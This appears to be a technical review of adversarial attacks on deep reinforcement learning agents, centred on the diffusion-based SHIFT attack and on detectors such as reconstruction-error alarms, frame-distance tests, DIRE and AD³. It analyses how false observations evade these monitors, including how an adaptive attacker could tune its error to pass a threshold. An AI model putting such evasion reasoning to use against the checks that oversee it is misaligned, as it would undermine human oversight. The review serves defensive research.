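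SHIFT-I replaces every screen whatever the attack rate, and in Pong the rate makes no difference. On Freeway the agent does better when SHIFT-I steers it more often, contrary to Sun and colleagues' summary that losses grow with the attack rate. The undefended agent and DP-DQN both show this reversal between rates of 25% and 100%. The reason isn't clear, but the pattern suggests that much of SHIFT-I's harm comes from cutting the agent off from the real game. A run with imaginary screens but no policy guidance would measure that harm. If it did nearly as much damage as the full attack, the two gradients and the penalty on reconstruction error would matter much less than the choice of history.

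SHIFT lowered the scores of defended PPO agents much more than older attacks did. In Pong, PGD with a budget of 1/255 brought the undefended agent from 21 to −21, but the agent scored 20.8 when defended with DMBP. SHIFT-O brought the same defended agent down to −12.3 and SHIFT-I to −20.0. When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, the agent scored 1.6, a narrow win. On Highway, the defended agent scored 22.5 in clean play, 16.8 under a norm-bounded attack made for PPO, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I. Small differences on Highway mean little, because the undefended agent's clean return of 23.3 had a standard deviation of 9.6, but the drops under SHIFT are large.

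### Changed scenes or leftover noise

Sun and colleagues attribute SHIFT's success to changes in the content of the image, such as a pedestrian disappearing or a ball appearing in a different place. The Freeway results suggest that this only partly explains its success against undefended agents.

SHIFT-O left the undefended agent with 1.2 crossings, SA-DQN with 19.4 and WocaR-DQN with 20.2. The latter two are trained to respond smoothly to small changes. This training should hardly help if SHIFT-O works purely by drawing plausible false scenes, because the best response to a false scene is still the wrong response to the real one. The simplest explanation is that the false screens also contained off-manifold noise, which the undefended network reacted to and the smoother ones mostly did not. Part of the gap may come from the attack settings, since Sun and colleagues used weaker policy guidance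 against the two smoother agents.

The other environments don't show the same gap. In Pong, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost every point, as did the undefended agent. Moving the ball changes the picture only slightly but has a large effect on which action is right, so false scenes alone may be enough to defeat the agents. In AirSim, the three agents with robust training did worse than the undefended one.

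Another measurement, structural similarity (SSIM), is consistent with the Freeway returns. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures window by window, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, SHIFT-O's screens had an average SSIM of 0.9990 with the true ones. The 4-by-8-pixel car from the earlier example touches 140 of the 6,084 windows of 7 by 7 pixels in a frame. Erasing it from a flat stretch of road would lower those windows' scores to nearly 0 and the frame's average to about 0.98. An average of 0.9990 would then correspond to one erased car in roughly every 23 frames.

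SHIFT-O changed the agent's action in 22.8% of steps. Unless the paper's SSIM uses a very different window, most of those actions must have changed in response to something smaller than a missing car, perhaps a car or chicken displaced by a pixel, or a faint pattern that survived the denoising. Sun and colleagues define semantics-changing states precisely but do not report how many of SHIFT's screens meet that definition.

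### Reconstruction errors on Freeway

The most detailed comparison of attacks uses DP-DQN on Freeway. Besides PGD, it includes PA-AD, which also adds bounded noise but uses a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning, to choose the direction of the noise. The rotation and the one-pixel shift come from Ezgi Korkmaz's search for simple changes to the whole picture that trained agents are sensitive to.

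| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 |
| Picture rotated by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 |
| Picture moved by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

SHIFT does the most harm and has by far the lowest error. The column for changed actions also shows that policy guidance directs the attack to moments when changing an action does more harm. Rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did, but it reduced the return of 30 by only about 3 crossings, while SHIFT-O reduced it by about 8. Rotation is applied regardless of what the agent is about to do, whereas SHIFT-O steers the agent toward actions with a low value in the true state.

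The errors of the other attacks follow the theory reasonably well. Stronger noise gives a higher error than weak noise, and moving the picture by one pixel gives a higher error still, because every edge lands where no clean screen has one. Sun and colleagues got the highest error, 15.3, by changing the brightness and contrast of the screen, although the SSIM for this attack, 0.94, is well above the 0.75 of PGD at 15/255. Reconstruction error therefore responds to departures from ordinary screens, including some that leave the scene easy to recognise.

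It is much less certain that SHIFT's low score shows greater realism. SHIFT minimises the error of the same autoencoder that produces the score, while PGD, PA-AD and the transformations do not. A fairer test would score all the screens with a second autoencoder, trained separately. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet suggests that a low error would carry over to a similar autoencoder, but it might not carry over to one with a different design.

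Giving PGD the same penalty would also help. If its error came out near 1 too, the low score would be due to the penalty, not the diffusion model. According to the theory, PGD would then lose most of its remaining effect, because a small budget leaves little room for on-manifold changes.

### The error of clean screens

A reconstruction error of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical error for genuine screens. The paper's text and tables don't give that number, but we can estimate it from the first row of the table.

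If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD with a budget of 1/255 moves a screen by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.33. With a linear autoencoder, the reconstruction error can't change by more than the screen moves, so the average error of the true screens behind that row must be between about 3.1 and 3.8 (3.45 ± 0.33). If the noise is perpendicular to the existing reconstruction error, the Pythagorean theorem gives a clean value of √(3.45² − 0.33²), or about 3.43.

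The PA-AD result fits pixel values from 0 to 1 much better than values from 0 to 255. On the 0 to 1 scale, noise that uses the whole budget of 15/255 has a length of 4.94, so with a clean error of 3.43 the total error should be √(3.43² + 4.94²), or 6.02. The measured error is 6.06, though the agreement could be a coincidence. With the same budget, PGD's error was only 4.36, possibly because it did not use the whole budget at every pixel.

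So clean Freeway screens probably score about 3.4, more than three times as much as SHIFT's false ones. An error of 3.4 is equivalent to being off by about 10 grey levels at every pixel, or to leaving out one and a half cars of the size in the earlier example. The autoencoder seems to reconstruct real traffic rather badly, and SHIFT would be producing screens that it reconstructs more accurately than the game's own.

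An attack that always lowers the error would tend to do this, because a screen that lacks whatever the network fails to rebuild can have a lower error than a genuine one. The paper treats the screen with the lowest error as the most realistic, even though an unusually low error is not typical of genuine screens.

A defender could then add a lower threshold to the upper one. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for clean screens (the spread the paper gives for PGD at 1/255) and the reported 0.5 for SHIFT-O. An alarm for every error below 2.5 would catch more than 99% of SHIFT-O's screens and raise about two false alarms in a game of 2,000 decisions. With an upper threshold alone, SHIFT's low score would give it no advantage over PGD at 1/255, since both would pass.

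But a lower threshold would stop only an attacker who doesn't expect it. An attacker who expects it can aim for an error of 3.4 instead of the minimum, which is easier than what SHIFT already achieves and leaves more room for policy guidance.

The estimate assumes a particular pixel scale, that the autoencoder's error changes no faster than the picture does, and that the victims visit similar states under each attack. The last assumption is plausible on Freeway, because most of the screen is traffic. The crossing count at the top of the screen and the chicken's position differ between a good game and a bad one, but they would have to affect the error a great deal to account for a gap of 2.4.

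The second assumption doesn't fit the paper's other measurements. To lower the error from 3.4 to 1.0, SHIFT-O would have to change each screen by at least 2.4, which is nearly as much as erasing a car, or about 7 grey levels at every pixel. But its average SSIM with the true screens is 0.9990, slightly higher than the 0.9972 of PGD at 1/255. Sun and colleagues also report that screens generated from the history are closer to the true ones than PGD's, even when PGD has a small budget.

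One explanation is that the autoencoder is highly nonlinear, so certain small changes lower its error steeply. Realism guidance follows the gradient and would find these changes. Jiang and colleagues' attacks on detectors of generated images show that invisible perturbations can change reconstruction error substantially. If so, SHIFT's low score would partly reflect an adversarial attack on the autoencoder, and another autoencoder might score the same screens near 3.4.

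The other possible explanation is that SHIFT's screens were prepared differently from PGD's. Diffusion models often use pixel values from −1 to 1, and if the two sets reached the autoencoder on different scales or after different processing, the rows of the table would not be comparable. Scoring the true screens from the same games with the same code would show which explanation is right.

### What the penalty costs the attacker

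Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN agent, varying realism guidance and policy guidance separately. Realism guidance clearly lowered the reconstruction error of the false screens. Stronger policy guidance in SHIFT-O changed more of the agent's actions but also raised the error. They describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth.

These experiments confirm that each gradient has its intended effect. They don't show how much realism guidance weakens the attack, because the paper doesn't report returns with and without it. That comparison would show whether reconstruction error restricts an attack on an agent or only makes its output more realistic. Because SHIFT has no explicit size limit, the worked example on the penalty suggests that the attack loses little strength, but this is only a prediction.

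Comparing a single return with realism guidance to a single return without it would also not show whether the guidance helps the attacker, because the attacker can raise the policy guidance until the reconstruction error is as high as before. A more useful comparison would plot return against reconstruction error at many strengths of policy guidance, with and without realism guidance. If returns were lower with realism guidance at the same error, the guidance would help the attacker do more harm at a given level of apparent realism.

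How much the realism penalty weakens the attack probably depends on the victim. An undefended network reacts strongly to off-manifold noise, so avoiding that noise could weaken the attack considerably. DMBP and DP-DQN remove much of the noise anyway, so an attacker facing them should lose little by avoiding it. The ablations used only an undefended agent, where the penalty is likely to weaken the attack most. No run used realism guidance alone, so the ablations don't show whether it erases objects by itself.

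Sun and colleagues also tested SHIFT with the older DDPM type of diffusion model in place of the fast EDM model. In Pong, the undefended agent scored −20.6 with DDPM and −21.0 with EDM, while the agent with DMBP scored −10.4 and −14.0. The defended agent's scores had standard deviations of about 5 and 6, so the difference between them may be due to chance. SHIFT's effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular diffusion model.

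### Defences the experiments left out

Sun and colleagues tested five defences, so "all known defences" is too broad a description. They left out GRAD and PROTECTED, two methods based on game theory, because each takes more than 20 hours to train even in simpler environments without images. They also mention but did not test a framework by Zikang Xiong and colleagues that uses an autoencoder to detect and correct falsified observations. It would have been the most direct test of the penalty, because the victim's response would then depend on an autoencoder too.

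None of the five defences had been trained on SHIFT's screens, either. Sun and colleagues did adapt DMBP to Korkmaz's transformations by fine-tuning its diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted pictures. With the model trained on clean data, the defended Pong agent scored 14.6 when the picture was rotated by one degree. After fine-tuning, it scored 20.0 even at three degrees. They do not report a similar experiment with SHIFT.

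Fine-tuning works for rotation because a rotated screen still shows where the ball is, and the model can learn to undo the rotation. A SHIFT-O screen may not show the ball's true position, but any earlier screens the attacker left unaltered still show where it was. A model trained on such cases could learn to rely more on the history, so SHIFT-O at low attack rates should be the easiest version to defend against. SHIFT-I also falsifies the history, and training cannot recover information that the victim never receives.

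## Tests of detectors on attacked agents

An attack with low reconstruction error can still be detected, depending on the defender's alarm threshold and how many false alarms the defender will accept. SHIFT's false screens had the lowest average error of all the attacks compared on Freeway, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often an alarm based on their autoencoder would have gone off. The detectors they did run check how much the picture changes from one frame to the next and whether a diffusion model generated it.

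### Detectors that compare neighbouring frames

Two of their detectors, which they tried only on Freeway, use the Wasserstein-1 distance between each observation and the one before it. This distance is the least work needed to turn one picture into the other by moving brightness around, where work is the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. If a car covers 32 pixels and is brighter than the road by 0.5, it holds 16 units of extra brightness, so the distance is 16 if the car moves one pixel and 800 if it moves 50. The Euclidean distance, by contrast, stays at 4 once the car's old and new positions no longer overlap, however far the car has moved.

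In clean play the traffic moves steadily, so the Wasserstein distance should stay within a narrow range. A car that jumps across the screen or noise that changes with every frame should increase the distance.

The median-deviation detector computes the median of the distances in clean play and their median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a distance and that median. It raises an alarm when three distances in a row exceed the median by more than five median absolute deviations.

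The other detector, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), looks for small shifts that persist. It keeps a running total S and raises an alarm when the total passes 3. In its standard form, the update is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 1.5)

where z_t is the amount by which the latest distance exceeds its normal value. The paper doesn't give the unit of z_t. The published distances are around 0.001 and could never reach these settings, so z_t probably counts standard deviations of clean play. A single excess of 5 would then trigger the alarm at once. A steady excess of 2 would trigger it at the seventh step, and a steady excess of 1 never would.

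The two detectors agreed on every attack. The table includes MinBest, an older norm-bounded attack that lowers the victim's score for its best action.

| Attack on Freeway | Average distance between frames (× 10⁻³) | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.81 | Silent |
| PGD, 15/255 | 1.63 | Alarm |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 0.88 | Alarm |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 1.75 | Alarm |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 0.82 | Silent |
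| PA-AD, 15/255 | 1.34 | Alarm |
| Picture rotated by one degree | 0.80 | Silent |
| Picture moved by one pixel | 0.80 | Silent |
| SHIFT-O | 0.89 | Silent |
| SHIFT-I | 0.84 | Silent |

Neither detector uses reconstruction error, so SHIFT's low error can't explain why it passed both. Attacks with lower errors also weren't consistently harder to detect. Neither detector flagged rotating the picture or moving it by one pixel, which had errors of 6.41 and 9.32, but both flagged PGD at 15/255, which had an error of 4.36. MinBest and PGD at 1/255 had the same error, 3.45, but the detectors flagged only MinBest.

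Rotation goes undetected because these detectors measure only the differences between consecutive frames, and rotating every frame in the same way leaves those differences about the same as in clean play. The median-deviation detector would even accept a frozen screen, since the distance between frames would be zero and it flags only large distances.

The average distance doesn't fully explain the verdicts, because SHIFT-O has a slightly higher average than MinBest at 1/255. Sun and colleagues give one verdict per attack, without a detection rate or the number of games it is based on. A borderline verdict might differ in another game.

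Their settings were also very lenient. If clean distances followed a normal distribution, the limit of five median absolute deviations would equal about 3.4 standard deviations, and about one clean distance in 2,700 would exceed it. If successive distances were also independent, three in a row would exceed it about once in 20 billion steps. On the same assumptions, a defender willing to accept one false alarm in a Freeway game of 2,000 decisions could lower the multiplier from five to about two. Real distances are not independent, so the multiplier would have to be higher than two, but it could still be well below five.

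The CUSUM settings have a similar weakness. The distances for rotated screens, 0.80 with a spread of 0.2, are probably close to those of clean play, which would put SHIFT-O's average about 0.45 standard deviations above the clean average. CUSUM subtracts 1.5 at each step, so an excess that small never builds up. The usual choice is to subtract half the shift to be detected, here about 0.225. With a threshold of 11, CUSUM would then catch SHIFT-O within about 50 decisions on average and raise roughly one false alarm a game. This estimate again assumes that distances are independent and normally distributed, and SHIFT-O's excess may partly reflect the game unfolding differently. Still, it suggests that CUSUM missed SHIFT-O as much because of its settings as because of the attack.

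A distance that adds up changes over the whole picture is also poor at detecting one false object. Suppose each of the ten cars moves about one pixel between decisions. If SHIFT-O draws one of them a pixel too far along, the total rises by about a tenth, which is less than its normal spread of about a quarter of the average.

Sun and colleagues argue that their evaluations show that objects appearing or vanishing under SHIFT-O are hard to notice in complex environments. The results from these detectors are weak evidence for that, because neither detector uses any knowledge of cars. A program that tracked each car and checked its speed would be a much harder test for the attack.

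### A detector of diffusion-generated images

A defender could also check whether a screen came from a diffusion model. DIRE, one of the detectors that Jiang and colleagues attacked, adds noise to a picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. As with the other detectors of generated images, a low error suggests that the picture was generated. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to separate clean screens from ordinary diffusion outputs by this error, then tested it on SHIFT's screens.

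| Game | Ordinary diffusion outputs flagged | SHIFT-O flagged | SHIFT-I flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeway | 95.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The paper does not report how many clean screens the classifier flags, and a defender would need that rate to judge these results. If the rate is about 4%, DIRE does not distinguish SHIFT's screens from clean ones. If it is only 0.1%, a game of 2,000 decisions would produce about 2 flags without an attack and about 80 under SHIFT-O, so a defender who counted flags over a game would easily catch the attack.

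Sun and colleagues conjecture that policy guidance pushes the screens off the diffusion model's manifold, which would raise the reconstruction error to a level typical of real screens, but they did not test this. If they are right, the same screens have an unusually low error under the autoencoder and a high one under the diffusion model. The two networks may well differ in this way, but then a low error under one of them is weak evidence of realism in general.

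Other steps in SHIFT could also explain the result, since realism guidance and the unusual weighting of the history both change the screens. The classifier may simply have learned the quirks of ordinary outputs, which any change to the generating procedure might remove.

SHIFT-I provides a simple test of the conjecture, because it uses no policy guidance to generate the screens between attacks. If policy guidance is what defeats DIRE, the classifier should flag nearly all of these screens. SHIFT-I would then be easy to detect at a low attack rate, even though it did great harm at that rate.

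### Detectors built for agents

The victim's own defence can include an autoencoder. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) built such a defence for five simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Each robot observes 11 to 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of an image.

Xiong and colleagues' detector is a recurrent autoencoder, which processes observations in order and retains information from earlier ones. It flags an observation when any single number in it differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second autoencoder, the denoiser, then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. They trained the denoiser by applying two kinds of attack to recorded clean observations, so they didn't have to attack a running robot. They then tested the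 defence on these two attacks and two others, all norm-bounded.

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, training method and attack when the attacker didn't know about the defence. One attack on the humanoid robot left the undefended agent with a reward of 420 and the defended one with 5,125. The gain was sometimes small, as with another agent whose reward rose from 1,582 to 1,741. Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their usual reward.

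False alarms matter less in this design because an alarm only triggers the denoiser. The detector classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly, so it raised false alarms on at most one in 20. At that rate, a game of Freeway would produce 100 false alarms. When one of the agents was under attack, the detector missed almost no falsified observations, but its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.82. With so few misses, that score means about three in ten alarms were false.

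Xiong and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. The attacker computed the noise through the denoiser and the policy together, and in three of the four attacks also lowered the detector's reconstruction error. This is the same idea as SHIFT's realism guidance, except that the attacker lowers the error of the detector in use. In the worst case, the agent's reward was 28% lower than under the attack that ignored the defence.

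In more than half of the 40 combinations, however, the agent earned more under the adaptive attack than under the original one, in one case 63% more. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' random codes and the difficulty of fooling two networks at once. But an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the original attack, so knowing more should never make the attack weaker. The increases suggest that the search for noise worked badly. A more patient attacker could average the gradients over many random codes, so the 28% is probably an underestimate. The attacks were also norm-bounded, and in theory a penalty on reconstruction error weakens such attacks the most. The results cover only the agents' rewards, not how many alarms the adaptive attacks avoided.

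Visual foresight, a detector that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It compares the agent's action values for the predicted frame with those for the observed one, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. The agent then acts on the predicted frame instead. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) rebuilt this defence and tested it on DQN agents that see four frames at a time.

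In Pong, the defended agent won 21 to 0 under a one-step gradient attack that computes new noise for each state, while an undefended agent lost every point. The defence did much worse against universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that the attacker computes once and adds to every state. With noise of at most 0.01 per pixel, two of these attacks brought the defended agent down to roughly a tie, and a third made it lose every point. This may be because a constant pattern also appears in the earlier frames, so the network carries it into the prediction. Tekgul and Marchal attribute the result instead to the accuracy of the prediction and the choice of threshold. Their attacks were not designed to evade visual foresight, so an adaptive attack might do more harm.

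Like DMBP, visual foresight relies on a genuine history, so it should work better against SHIFT-O at low attack rates than against SHIFT-I. Its prediction could still expose SHIFT-I when the chicken's movement doesn't match the agent's last action.

Tekgul and Marchal also designed a detector that ignores the observations and watches what the agent does. Their AD³ counts how often each action follows each other action in 12 clean games, and sets its threshold with another 24. During play, it compares the current game's frequencies with the clean ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

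D = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of an action in the two sets of games. In an invented example, an agent that has just moved up moves up again 90% of the time in clean play but only 60% of the time under attack. The divergence is then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same in both sets.

AD³ detected all five attacks in Pong without errors, for agents trained by three methods. On Freeway, its results were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. In the other three, it missed between a fifth and half of the attacks. Tekgul and Marchal note that the attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the actions in some Freeway games. SHIFT-O changed a similar share of DP-DQN's actions on Freeway, while SHIFT-I changed about half. AD³ might therefore detect SHIFT-I more easily, although the changed actions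 may not follow one another in unusual ways.

AD³ is slow to detect attacks. For DQN agents, it ignores the first 400 steps of a game and then examines windows of 200 steps, so it needs nearly a third of a Freeway game before it can raise an alarm. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked games often ended too soon. This delay may be acceptable in Pong, where Tekgul and Marchal let the agent suspend the game after an alarm and so avoid a loss, but it would make the method useless in a car that is about to hit a pedestrian.

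Tekgul and Marchal did not test an adaptive attack on AD³. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade AD³ by attacking less often, as SHIFT can, but would then do less damage.

According to Sun and colleagues, a 2023 detector by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measures the local curvature of a loss that compares the agent's action probabilities with a target. Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the observation changes. Such a detector could work well against off-manifold noise, but a plausible false scene need not cause unusual curvature. Sun and colleagues report no test of this detector against SHIFT.

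### Detecting an attack over time

Even weak evidence adds up if an attack lasts long enough. Suppose an ideal detector knows the distribution of observations with and without the attack, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two at each step. If the steps are independent and the defender accepts one false alarm in N steps, detection takes about log(N)/D steps. With N = 2,000, that is 76 steps for D = 0.1 and 7,600 steps, or nearly four games of Freeway, for D = 0.001.

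An attacker who needs only one game can therefore leave some evidence and still escape. An attacker can stay hidden forever only if D is zero, which is the aim of illusory attacks. Any other attacker has to balance the damage it does against the evidence it leaves. Russo and Proutiere studied this balance in 2022 for attacks on the control channel, where the attacker changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. Sun and colleagues say that Russo and Proutiere's detection method inspired the two frame detectors.

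*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyzes an attack that, like SHIFT-I, shows the agent an imaginary course of events. The attacker first eavesdrops to learn how the system behaves, then feeds the agent states simulated from that learned model while steering the real system elsewhere. The agent has no model of the system, only estimated action values.

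Their detector relies on the fact that these values should agree with what happens next. For an action a in state s that leads to state s′ with reward r, it computes the deviation

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. In a clean system the average deviation for each pair of state and action is close to zero, apart from errors in the agent's own estimates. In the Freeway example, waiting is worth 17.9. If γ is 0.99 and waiting brings no immediate reward, the next screens should be worth about 18.1 on average. If the attacker's simulated traffic is too light, they might be worth 18.6, and the average deviation would be about −0.5.

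If the agent's Q-values are wrong by at most ε, the average deviation in clean play can't exceed (1 + γ)ε in the long run, so the detector raises an alarm above that level. Let Φ be the smallest shift that the attacker's modelling errors cause for any pair of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the detector reliably catches the attack without false alarms if

ν · Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

where ν is the fraction of time the attacker is active. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a constant attack has to shift the averages by at least 0.4, which the shift of 0.5 in the example satisfies. If the attacker is active only a quarter of the time, the required shift rises to 1.6 and the guarantee no longer applies.

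This condition is cautious because it uses the smallest shift, so it covers even an agent that visits only the states the attacker models best. The detector looks for the largest deviation, so in practice a single badly modelled situation could reveal the attacker if the agent meets it often enough.

The outcome depends on whether the agent or the attacker has learned more. Rani and Franceschetti show that, with any detector, the agent's training time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, and that their own detector achieves this rate. The training time their detector requires also scales with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their experiment, but about 4 million for γ = 0.99. The proportional growth may therefore be of little practical help to an agent that plans far ahead.

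SHIFT favours the attacker, who has a clean copy of the environment and can collect unlimited data. But SHIFT-I doesn't simulate the game faithfully. Policy guidance selects screens for the harm they do, and the chicken's movements may not match the agent's actions. Both could shift the average deviation, even if the diffusion model had learned the game perfectly.

Rani and Franceschetti tested the theory on a very small problem, in which an agent moved among 11 positions on a line with three possible actions. The detector succeeded when the agent had trained on 5,000 steps and the attacker on 1,000. In simulations with other training times, a straight line separated the cases where detection was likely from those where it was unlikely, as the theory predicts. The guarantee requires the agent to see the same pairs of state and action repeatedly, but an agent that acts on images hardly ever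 sees exactly the same screen twice. They leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

### Missing tests

The most direct test would be to run SHIFT against an alarm based on an independently trained autoencoder, with a threshold set on clean screens. It should report the detection rate at every false alarm rate. It should count alarms over whole games, because a detector that flags only a few percent of false screens can still expose an attack that lasts for hundreds of steps. It should also include alarms triggered by unusually low reconstruction errors.

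The published detectors were also not trained on SHIFT's screens. A defender could add these screens to the training data of the DIRE classifier, which already learns from labelled examples, or train a new classifier on short sequences of frames. If detection then rose to 95%, the present result would reflect only the lack of such training. A further test should then give the attacker access to the retrained detector, because a classifier that detects one version of an attack may miss the next.

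Sun and colleagues describe SHIFT as perceptually stealthy but report no experiment with human observers. Their evidence consists of example pictures, SSIM and a similar measure called LPIPS. Both measures compare the false screen with the true one, which someone monitoring the agent's camera feed would not have. A suitable experiment would show people short clips with and without an attack and ask which are genuine. Still images would not be enough, because a car that flickers in and out under SHIFT-O may look normal in any single frame.

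## Other ways to make attacks on agents plausible

Reconstruction error is only one standard of plausibility. An attacker can instead require a false screen to fool a second network, resemble the true screen, or fit a normal course of play. Each standard detects some signs of falsification and misses others.

### A discriminator for single frames

Three years before SHIFT, *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) presented advRL-GAN, an attack built on a generative adversarial network. (Shiliang Sun, the second author, is not the Sun who led the work on SHIFT.) In such a network, a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to score them lower than real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that score higher.

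In advRL-GAN, an encoder turns the true screen into a list of numbers, the latent features. The attack adds a learned perturbation to these features, and the generator decodes the result into the false screen s̃. The attacker doesn't need the inside of the victim's network, but does need to know which action the victim rates lowest in the true state. Training minimises the average of

−D(s̃) + 10 · L_adv + 0.1 · L_latent + 10 · L_pixel

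D(s̃) is the discriminator's score for the false screen. L_adv is meant to steer the victim towards the action it rates lowest. L_latent is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the perturbed features and a standard normal distribution, on the assumption that features near the centre decode into ordinary pictures. For a feature with mean μ and variance 1, this divergence is μ²/2, so a mean of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 and a mean of 3 gives 4.5. L_pixel is the absolute difference between the false screen and the true one.

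A separate training step rewards the attacker for the victim's losses, so the attacker also learns from the later effects of a false screen. It's unclear how L_adv works, because the printed formula takes the logarithm of the attacker's latent output instead of the victim's action probabilities.

The discriminator serves the same purpose as SHIFT's autoencoder, but it learns from false screens as well as clean ones, so it can also respond to how often a screen occurs. For example, an attack on Freeway might always show an empty road. If empty roads sometimes occur in the game, an autoencoder should reconstruct each of these screens well, but a discriminator can learn that they are far too common among the false screens and lower their scores. In theory, the generator has to match the whole distribution of clean screens, whereas an attacker facing an autoencoder could show the same plausible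 screen every time.

Yu and Sun tested the attack on undefended agents in six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Chopper Command, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert. The table gives average returns for three of them. The other attacks that lack access to the victim's network compute noise against a substitute agent and rely on that noise to work on the victim too.

| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best other attack without access | Best attack with access |
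|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −12.1 | 19.5 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,767 | 1,890 | 250 |

The advantage over the other attacks without access is large only in Pong, where noise computed for the substitute hardly affected the victim. For one attack with access, the paper reports a Pong score of −22, which is below the lowest possible score.

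These attacks seem to have left the scene mostly intact. In Pong, advRL-GAN changed each pixel by an average of 0.000155 on a scale from 0 to 1, which adds up to about 1.1 per screen if the screens measure 84 by 84 pixels. Erasing the ball in the earlier example, where four pixels differ from the background by 0.6, takes a total change of 2.4. So the attack could have erased the ball from fewer than half of the false screens, even if it changed nothing else. The published difference images show changes concentrated on the agent's paddle in Pong and on the paddle and ball in Breakout. Yu and Sun remark that the false screens look the same as the true ones to a person.

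They also measured how a realism constraint affects the damage an attack does, which Sun and colleagues did not do for realism guidance. When they retrained the attack without the discriminator, it did more damage in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and less in the other three games. In Pong, the victim's score fell by a further 8.6 points, to nearly the minimum, but the average change to the screen became 19 times as large.

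Removing a constraint can't weaken the best possible attack, so the losses in those three games probably come from problems in training. The same must be true of Pong without the pixel distance, where the victim won by about 20 points despite the attack. The results suggest that a discriminator can make an attack considerably weaker, but the training is too erratic to tell by how much.

Sun and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only Korkmaz had previously identified the limits of norm-bounded attacks on agents, but Yu and Sun had already objected that pixel distances ignore an image's meaning and produce unnatural results. Sun and colleagues also treat attacks based on generative adversarial networks as a method for classifiers that would need substantial changes to work on agents, although advRL-GAN already included such changes.

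SHIFT goes further than advRL-GAN. Its attacks aim to change the scene, and its diffusion model takes the history into account, while advRL-GAN uses only the current screen. Yu and Sun also ran no detector on their false screens. They base their claim of naturalness on the small pixel distances and the difference images.

### Simple changes to the whole picture

The attacks in Ezgi Korkmaz's 2023 paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, are much simpler. They change the brightness and contrast of the whole screen, or blur, rotate or shift it. They require no knowledge of the victim's policy and almost no computation. Korkmaz judges them by how similar the altered screen looks to the true one.

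Sun and colleagues repeated these attacks on an undefended agent and two defended ones: SA-DQN, which is trained for smoothness, and DMBP, which uses a diffusion model. The table shows the agents' scores in Pong.

| Change to the screen | Undefended | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
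| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

Shifting the image by one pixel made SA-DQN lose every point. Its training covers small changes in the value of each pixel, but a shift changes the pixels along every edge by the full contrast between the two sides. An agent can therefore be robust to norm-bounded noise and still fail on an image that a person could barely distinguish from the original.

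On Freeway, the same changes did less harm. SA-DQN made between 21 and 27 crossings and DMBP between 27.2 and 33.2, compared with about 34 for an undefended agent that was not attacked.

Sun and colleagues argue that diffusion-based defences can undo such changes because the ball keeps its position relative to the paddles. The defences need fine-tuning on altered screens to handle larger changes. After fine-tuning, DMBP scored 18.8 even against a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other.

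Their formal definition of a semantics-changing state doesn't quite fit this argument. It takes the screen nearest to the altered one that the game could produce, and compares it with the true state. If the whole picture moves by one pixel, the fixed parts don't match any valid screen, so which screen is nearest depends on the moving parts. It will often show the ball one pixel away from its true position. Under the definition, the shift has then changed the meaning of the screen, although the agent should act as before.

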